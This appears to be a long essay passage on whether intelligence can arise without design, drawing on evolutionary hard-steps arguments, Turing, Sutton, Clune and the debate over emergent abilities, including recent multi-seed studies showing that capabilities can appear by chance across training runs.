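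Evolution has also produced clever animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved their large nervous systems, good memories and tool use separately. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lines evolve the same ability independently, and it is evidence that the ability is not absurdly hard to reach.

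Animal intelligence is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation. All these animals also inherited something from their common ancestor, and that inheritance may have been a rare stroke of luck. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with the same light-sensitive proteins, which the shared ancestor already had. No other species on Earth has reached the human level. That may be because the final steps to it are hard, or because the first species to get there takes over the niche and drives its rivals to extinction.

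Later biology has strengthened the case for convergence somewhat. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that nervous systems evolved only once. Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued in *The ctenophore genome and the evolutionary origins of neural systems* (2014) that comb jellies evolved neurons independently of other animals, though biologists still dispute this. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in the brains of chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits of birds and mammals do similar jobs but develop at different times and from different regions, which suggests that they evolved separately.

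### What the timing shows

The dates of evolutionary events also partly favour the sceptics. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. He saw no obvious connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun, so he thought the typical time for intelligence to evolve was probably either much shorter or much longer than the time available. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early on Earth. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that most planets like Earth stop being habitable before intelligence evolves.

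Robin Hanson, an economist, used a thought experiment about locks to work out how many improbable steps evolution could have taken. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, 0.2 to 0.3 hours each. A lock that needed a million years on average would also take about that long in a successful attempt, because only people who open it quickly finish within the hour. The time left over also tends to be about as long as each hard lock took.

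The spacing of events therefore gives information about the number of hard steps, but hardly any about how hard each one was. If a planet is habitable for a time T and evolution has to complete n hard steps in order, then among the planets that succeed, the share that finish by time t is

(t / T)^n

Shulman and Bostrom take Earth's habitable period as about 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining, so intelligence had evolved by the time 80 per cent of the period had passed. If this took seven hard steps, 21 per cent (0.8^7) of successful planets would have finished this early, and Earth's timing would be unremarkable. If it took a hundred, only about two in ten billion would have. This rules out the idea that luck helped evolution at hundreds of points. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

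Where the hard steps in evolution fell matters for the prospects of AI, because engineers who start with working computers don't need to repeat the origin of life or the first complex cells, however unlikely those were. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the evolutionary argument, while SSA gives mixed results and perhaps moderate support.

Researchers have since disagreed about what the timing evidence shows. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added the dates of earlier transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, to a similar model. They found that the expected waiting times for these transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Daniel Mills and colleagues question the model itself in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution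 of intelligent life* (2025). They propose that humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them, for instance by gaining enough oxygen. If so, the dates are poor evidence that any step was improbable.

### The cost of running evolution again

Even if evolution didn't depend on luck, simulating it would take a lot of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much by counting neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, and they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes between a few and about 10^10 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation would also have to run a billion times faster than real time.

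They put the total at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year. The figures they list give a lower end of about 10^34, which makes the task harder. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16. Computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would only just reach 10^31.

Engineers could avoid much of this waste. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it consisted of things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Intelligence also uses energy and delays maturity, so selection often worked against it. An engineer could reward reasoning directly and set a smooth series of increasingly hard tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to narrow that down. If Hard were true, the computation needed would rise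 again, because an engineer might have to simulate billions of planets to get one success.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, about 10^41 operations, in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Training Open-1B took roughly 4 × 10^21 operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. A model trained with a million times as much computation would still use less than a ten-trillionth of Cotra's figure.

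Language models got their abilities through a process very different from evolution. Gradient descent takes far less computation, and the models learn from text that intelligent beings had already written, which evolution didn't have. The models' success is good evidence that engineers can find capable systems without understanding them, but it doesn't show whether a search could find such systems from scratch with a feasible amount of computation.

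### Turing's child machine

The idea of a more efficient search guided by a teacher is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950) wanted to program a computer to converse so well that a questioner might take it for a person. He guessed that this would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

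Turing thought there had to be a faster way, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that the program could therefore be short. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection.

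Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, partly because people aren't limited to random mutations. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. Gradient descent automates a version of this process.

Turing also foresaw the method's main oddity, which is that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

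Turing had no demonstration to offer. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noted that when a pupil is taught only by reward and punishment, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. A child who had to learn a poem this way would be punished many times. Next-token training largely avoids this problem because every token in the text provides a correction.

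### The bitter lesson

By 2019 the field had decades of experience to compare with Turing's guess. In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, concludes from this experience that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. He writes that this helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of computing power eventually overtakes those programs. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper.

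Sutton gives examples from four areas. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only methods for discovering them.

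Go provides an unusually clean test. DeepMind's first champion program, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games. In 2017 the company trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned only from the rules and games against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, so removing human knowledge had, if anything, helped.

Other examples support the case less clearly. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, judged positions with a formula that had about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that image networks work well partly because people designed convolution, which lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton does mention convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems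 keep. They disagree mainly about whether such ideas are minor exceptions or a large part of the achievement.

The lesson is therefore about what to design and gives no reason to think design is unnecessary. People still have to invent learning methods that scale. Sutton also doesn't count language models as a clear victory for his view. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they imitate what people have written and don't learn from their own experience.

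### Searching for the learning method itself

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, goes further and asks why people should design even the learning methods. He calls the usual practice the "manual" approach, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then somebody has to assemble them. He lists dozens of candidate blocks, including attention, memory and planning, and doubts that the list is close to complete. Assembly might be harder still, because a block that works well with some components can fail with others, and it would be hard to tell which of a hundred interacting parts had caused a fault.

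Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a search that starts simply and produces general AI by itself. Its three parts would search for network architectures, learning rules, and suitable tasks and environments to learn in. He considers the third part the hardest and least studied.

Clune has two main reasons for optimism about AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs). One is evolution, which he calls an existence proof. The other is a pattern in the history of machine learning, in which people first write a whole system by hand, then let it learn some parts, and finally let it learn everything. Vision went through all three stages. By 2019 automatic search had also found an architecture that beat human designs on ImageNet. Clune thought an AI-GA would probably reach general AI before the manual approach did, but said he was very uncertain.

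Two systems that Clune helped to build show what such a search has achieved so far. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues described in 2019, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and moves promising walkers from one course to another. Some of its walkers mastered courses that direct training from scratch could not solve. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests each version and keeps a growing collection of variants to build on. Its score on a standard test of software repair rose from 20 to 50 per cent, though the search changed only the program around a language model, not the model itself. Nobody specified the improvements in either system, but people supplied much of what each started with.

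The models that became widely capable after 2019 use several building blocks from Clune's list for the manual path, including attention, which people invented and tuned. Nearly everything else in them comes from training, so they follow neither of his two paths exactly.

### "Grown, not crafted"

The best-known slogan for the view that capabilities can arise without design is "Grown, Not Crafted", the title of the second chapter of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, they answer the objection that nobody can build what they don't understand by arguing that gradient descent has taken the field a long way without much understanding of intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without any.

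In *Why does gradient descent matter?* Yudkowsky and Soares add that an expert can know a great deal about how to grow an AI and very little about how the grown AI works. This sounds like the reverse of Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 and 2008, in which he mocked people who hoped to build a mind without understanding it. He has changed his view of what such people can achieve. According to a critic's account in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, in 2023 he apparently still doubted that existing methods would lead to general AI, but thought the money flowing into the field might lead someone to a method that would. His view of why understanding matters has changed much less. He and Soares write that a lack of it "constrains engineering", because developers who ask for a new ability get whatever mostly works, not a mechanism that somebody chose. They also think intelligence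 is probably understandable in principle (*Is intelligence understandable in principle?*), and that people haven't worked it out yet.

*“Obvious” Insights Take Time* acknowledges that growing an AI is difficult. It warns that a programmer who tried gradient descent from the bare description would probably soon run into an error, and that simple-looking insights can take decades to find. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott stresses that such systems are products of research and engineering. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, plans to use its tools to influence what a model learns from each piece of data, which it calls "intentional design". This could make a grower more of a designer, even though the grower still wouldn't write any of the parameters.

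### Gradient descent is not natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue that a trained AI's wants will be hard to predict, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would come to enjoy ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book accuse of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the dispute, but their argument doesn't depend on that stake.

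Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. The genome contains nothing that a person learns in life. Evolution thus resembles a search for a good learning algorithm, and gradient descent resembles the learning itself. They conclude that training data should predict an AI's behaviour fairly well, as upbringing does for people. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

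Their subject is what AI systems will want, but the distinction also matters for what they can do. It makes gradient descent look like a more powerful search than evolution, which helps explain why it needs so much less computation. It also weakens the proof by example. Evolution produced the brain's learning method over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then uses that method for a lifetime. If training corresponds only to the lifetime, somebody or something still has to do evolution's part. In current AI, people do much of it when they choose the architecture and the training procedure. The case for search alone therefore depends on either Turing's hope that little mechanism is necessary at the start or Clune's hope that a computer can find the mechanism too.

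Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the algorithm, not the engineer, controls every parameter, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same loss. This reply is good for situations the training data doesn't cover, but weaker where a developer can observe bad behaviour and train against it.

### Breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with animal breeding. They answer Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will favour selfish ones, as natural selection usually does among animals. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: members of a population vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and descendants inherit the differences.

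Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet these conditions, but domesticated dogs such as spaniels meet them too. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and many breeds have become meek and obedient because aggressive dogs left fewer puppies. The traits that selection produces depend on who or what is selecting. People decided which AI systems to develop, release and abandon, so GPT-5 did not descend from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

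Boudry and Friederich also describe how AI development is less Darwinian than breeding. Engineers can predict the effects of some changes, so they don't have to wait for lucky mutations. They can redesign a system in one large step, and they copy ideas from competitors, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. Even when a team uses an evolutionary algorithm, people set it up and decide what to do with the winner. Boudry and Friederich would expect real natural selection only if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without human control, and they agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

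If they are right, the success of trained models is little evidence of what happens when nobody is trying to produce intelligence. It is better evidence of what people can get when they know what they want but not how it works. Breeders were in that position for thousands of years, and they produced herding dogs and scent hounds before anyone knew about genes.

Breeders also get traits they didn't select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, selecting only for tameness. After several generations, some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur. Kathryn Lord and colleagues found in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019) that the foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where some of these traits already existed, so it is uncertain how much of the change came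 from Belyaev's selection.

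## Whether new capabilities arrive at a set scale or by chance

A fox breeder who notices floppy ears can raise more litters to see how often the trait comes back, but a company that finds an unplanned ability in its largest language model usually can't afford to train the model again. It therefore can't tell whether every model of that size would have the ability or whether this one gained it by chance. Researchers first argued about whether such abilities appear suddenly as models grow. More recent experiments, which repeat the training with many random seeds, suggest that both sides overlooked the role of chance.

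### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In the paper's typical graph, scores stay at the level of guessing over several model sizes and then rise steeply. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit sums right, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

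In one of their cases, a larger model gained an ability that researchers had expected to require a different design. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

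Wei and colleagues did not think that an ability always appears at the same scale. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion were close to guessing, perhaps because of better training data. One team found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, and another soon got a similar benefit at 11 billion. On this evidence, the threshold depends on the whole training recipe. But this view still implies that two models trained with the same recipe at the same size will be on the same side of the threshold.

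### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. They start from the smooth fall of the loss as models grow. Suppose that a model with N parameters has the loss per token

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token is

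p(N) = exp(−(N / c)^α)

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right independently, and that the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. Then

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compares all-or-nothing marking to a combination lock. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit combination right half the time opens the lock in 0.1 per cent of attempts. At 70 per cent accuracy per digit it succeeds in 2.8 per cent of attempts, at 90 per cent in 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent in 90 per cent. The average number of correct digits rises steadily, from 5 to 7, 9 and then 9.9, but someone who recorded only whether the lock opened would see almost no success and then a leap.

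Small tests make the jump in ability look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent will get every question wrong on about nine in ten 100-question tests, so it will usually seem to have no ability. Large gaps between model sizes also make the jump look sharper. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outsiders in four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by asking those four models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing marking, the models' ability seemed to appear suddenly. When the team marked the same answers by the number of digit changes needed to correct them, the scores improved smoothly with size. When the team added many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under all-or-nothing marking.

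They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which earlier researchers had listed many emergent abilities. Over 92 per cent of the listed cases appeared under one of two scoring methods, which gave credit only if the model's output exactly matched the target text or if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. This figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two methods, since widely used methods will account for many of the jumps anyway. The test on LaMDA is more direct, because the model's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict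 enough score.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already conceded part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the right answers was falling in models whose accuracy had not yet improved. They also argued that a lack of partial credit can't explain every jump, because some occurred on tasks with a single short answer.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the work, concludes that nobody needs to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence. Schaeffer is a little more careful in the article, saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Ng similarly expects plenty of time to notice the problem if AI systems deceive people.

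The experiments don't support so broad a conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, not that language models can't have them. They also chose their gentler scores after the abilities had appeared, when they already knew which tasks to examine. And an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, as when one wrong digit in an account number sends a bank transfer to the wrong person.

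### Jumps that remain under gentler scores

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the argument about scoring fully explained away emergence. Several later studies support this view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against pretraining loss instead of the number of parameters. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This pattern appeared whether performance was measured by accuracy, Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

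*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports a jump within a single training run. After about 800 billion tokens, a model with 13 billion parameters improved sharply on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, both in accuracy and in the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The paper also compares two versions of the exam. In the standard version, the model reads four lettered options and answers with a letter. In the other, it picks the option whose full text it rates most likely to follow the question. Smaller models scored 25.9 per cent on the standard version, barely above chance, but 37.5 per cent on the other. They seem to have had some of the knowledge already but not the ability to connect an answer with its letter, so the larger model's jump may reflect a rather narrow skill.

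Continuous scores also don't make it easy to predict all-or-nothing ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a follow-up by Schaeffer and others, acknowledges that many tasks still show emergence under continuous scores. It also explains why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent passes if the other three get 25, 25 and 20, but fails if one of them gets 40. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability the model will give to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

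In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often a model's loss could be used to forecast its performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, performance followed the loss along a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, the scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse, went up and down, or jumped suddenly. One commonsense quiz had an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used much of the same setup. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may fix this, as they did for neural network training, which was also once notoriously unreliable.

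### One recipe, two outcomes

Nearly all of these graphs show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds. They conclude that, for some abilities, each training run either succeeds or fails, and that the chance of success rises gradually with model size. A graph can then show a sudden jump because a smaller model happened to fail and the next larger one succeeded.

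Their main test was addition. They trained small language models on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, to see whether the models had learned a method that works for longer numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, as a person does when carrying on paper. The prompts labelled the position of each digit. At every model size the team used 200 seeds, with the same hyperparameters and kind of data. They varied the size in two ways, by adding layers and by adding attention heads to each layer.

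At many model sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The team counted a run as successful if it got more than 20 per cent of answers right. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs, their average score and the average score over all runs rose much more gradually.

The same set of results can look both gradual and sudden. In a made-up example, a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed run 2 per cent at every model size, and the chance of success rises in equal steps from one size to the next.

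| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 19.6 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 37.2 | 2 |
| Large | 0.6 | 54.8 | 90 |
| Very large | 0.8 | 72.4 | 90 |

For the small model, 20% of runs score 90 and the rest score 2, so the mean is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 2 = 19.6. Each step up in size adds 17.6 points, which brings the mean to about 37 for the medium model and 55 for the large one, though no single run gets either score. The most common score jumps from 2 to 90 between the medium and large models, even though the share of high-scoring runs rises by the same 20 percentage points at each step.

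Suppose a laboratory can afford only one run at each size. There is a 54 per cent chance that its graph will show one clean jump, which may come at any of the three steps. There is a 39 per cent chance that a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, so the ability will seem to vanish with scale. In the remaining 8 per cent or so of cases, all four runs have the same outcome and the graph is flat. Four laboratories could easily measure carefully and still publish four different accounts of when this ability emerges.

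Zhao and colleagues found real curves of each kind. On a task that involved counting from one number to another, with 250 seeds at each size, the models with seed 93 showed a sudden breakthrough and the models with seed 205 improved steadily. They also found a range of sizes where wider networks did worse on average. Successful runs kept getting better throughout this range, but fewer runs succeeded. (A seed number means little across sizes, because a larger network needs more random numbers and uses them differently. Each point on such a curve is in effect a fresh draw.)

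Scale still matters in this account, but its role is more limited. No addition model with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers well, while some runs with three layers were highly successful. On the counting task, single-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all failed at longer ones, regardless of width. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size at which success is possible the minimum capacity. It can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so estimates based on one run per size tend to be too high.

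### Whether the two groups are real

All-or-nothing scoring could split models that vary smoothly in skill into two groups, by failing every model below a certain level and passing every model above it. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each addition model a continuous score, based on its loss on the worst digit of each answer. The runs still fell into two groups. However, one bad digit is enough to give an answer a bad score, so the result under an ordinary loss is better evidence.

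Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so the researchers started with a finished 0.5-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

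With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture, most models scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because they had not relearned to reply with one of the four answer letters. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around the level of guessing or higher. At 10 per cent, the models split into a group near zero and a group at 25 per cent or above. A larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never scored near zero on the 10 per cent mixture.

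The team then compared the models in the 10 per cent group by their exam loss, a measure with no pass mark. They used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had one peak, a distance as large as the one they found would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The training loss of the same models had a single smooth peak. The split was therefore specific to the exam, and a developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed it.

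An experiment with English grammar shows that failed runs may have learned something else. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary: "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A cruder rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions for which both rules give the same result, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. The larger models were more divided than the smaller ones. With six layers, most runs applied the correct rule nearly every time, and some applied the crude one nearly every time. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70 per cent because the models followed neither rule consistently. Changing the training data affected how likely a run was to learn the correct rule, but no mixture made every run learn it.

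*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes a similar split in a program that learns algebra by trial and error. Six of eight runs learned to solve several kinds of equation, with an average score of 0.83 out of 1. The other two solved mainly the easiest kind and got stuck in loops on new problems. Eight runs is a small sample, but the split came from a separate project that used a different training method.

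### How an ability arrives during training

An attention pattern is the weight an attention head gives to each earlier token. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues argue that a model gains certain abilities when its heads learn which tokens to attend to, and that this happens suddenly and partly by chance.

The team used the fifty Pythia runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model reads a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing token. They counted the ability as present if the model's most probable next token was correct, and looked for the first saved snapshot where this happened. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some seeds at smaller sizes never did. Among the successful runs, the timing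 varied from seed to seed, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next.

To find the cause, the team compared the last snapshot that failed with the first that succeeded. They ran the earlier snapshot on the prompt but forced one of its heads to use the attention pattern of the same head in the later snapshot, leaving everything else unchanged. After testing every head this way, they picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right token and replaced their patterns together. This recovered most of the difference between the two snapshots. Evidently, the earlier snapshot could already use the information and failed only because its heads didn't attend to the right place.

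In the copying task, the two most revealing heads spread their attention almost evenly before the change. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. In another task, Mary and John went to a shop, John gave a drink to someone, and the model had to predict who received it. One head attended strongly to "John" before the change and mostly to "Mary", the right answer, afterwards.

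The team built an artificial task that makes it easier to see why such patterns come suddenly, even though training adjusts every parameter a little at a time. The model reads 16 random binary digits and must produce 16 more. Each new digit is 1 if three particular digits of the input contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A model that uses two of the right three digits does no better than one that uses none, because the third is equally likely to change the answer or leave it unchanged. Training therefore gets hardly any signal from a pattern that is nearly right. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the model found another set of three. Models trained with different seeds found the sets in different orders.

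When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the heads towards the right digits, the model learned the task almost at once. Without this nudging, and with 32 input digits instead of 16, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns. Models with more heads learned better, and the team suggests that each head is another chance to find the right pattern. As an invented example, suppose each head had a 2 per cent chance of finding it in some stretch of training, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one head found it would be 15 per cent in a model with 8 heads and 73 per cent in a model with 64. The success rate could therefore rise smoothly with size even though each discovery is abrupt.

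This account is compatible with the smooth fall of the loss. If a model learns thousands of small skills at different times, its loss falls in thousands of tiny steps, which merge into a smooth curve on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues mention this idea, from work by Eric Michaud and others, as an interesting possibility under which some sudden abilities could be real.

The evidence for the mechanism has some weak points. The team chose the 16 heads because they helped on the same prompt it then used to show the effect. Prompts of the same kind also became solvable at different times. For the largest Pythia models, the important heads overlapped only partly from one prompt to the next, though almost five times as much as randomly chosen heads would. Late snapshots are 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" means within 1,000 steps. The swap shows what was missing just before the ability appeared,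 but not that attention was the main obstacle throughout training up to that point.

### From small models to large ones

Every clear case of a split between seeds comes from a small model. Zhao and colleagues' addition models are small enough to train on a single GPU in a few hours. Their Qwen models are larger, but all 80 in a group began with the same pretrained parameters except in the replaced layers, so the experiment imitates 80 training runs without repeating the original pretraining. It also tests whether a damaged model relearns to answer in letters, which is quite different from gaining a new ability. The largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues tested is smaller than either Qwen model, and they say that more sophisticated abilities may behave differently.

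Two studies repeated the pretraining of somewhat larger models. One of them, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on several standard tests differed a great deal between seeds, even when the models saw the data in the same order, but accuracy on one test of everyday common sense was relatively stable. Large differences alone do not show that the runs fall into two distinct groups, and eight runs would seldom be enough to tell whether they do.

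Madaan and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, using ten seeds and the same data in the same order. At the end of training, the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.12 points on the common-sense test and 1.75 on a short programming test. This seems to be evidence against a large role for chance on those two tests. But the experiment, the biggest with repeated seeds, ended too early to show whether the runs would separate on the lettered version of MMLU, the one test where a jump was known to be coming. All ten models still scored no better than random guessing on it when training stopped at 210 billion tokens, and the jump in their larger model came at about 800 billion.

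Nobody has published a comparable study of the largest models, and the existing results could apply to them in more than one way. Larger Pythia models were more reliable at copying, and the larger Qwen relearned the exam format every time. If that continues, the best commercial models will all have the elementary skills, whatever their seed. But a larger model can also learn things that smaller ones could not, and its chance of learning those may still be low. The six-layer grammar models, which were more divided than the three-layer ones, are a small example. Chance probably matters most for abilities that a model of a given size can only just learn.

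A broad capability may vary less between runs than the skills that make it up. If each run gains or misses each of many skills independently, the differences mostly cancel, as they did over Jordan's test photographs. Two models could have almost the same breadth while differing on many individual skills, which would fit the results of van der Wal and colleagues. The differences no longer cancel if many skills depend on an earlier one, because a run that missed a basic skill, such as copying from earlier text, could also miss the whole group that depends on it.

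### Forecasting an ability that nobody planned

If abilities arrive at a set scale, a developer can't foresee them by studying smaller models, but needs to test only one large model. If tests show that it lacks some dangerous ability, other models trained with the same recipe at the same size should lack it too. Surprises come only when somebody trains a larger model or changes the recipe.

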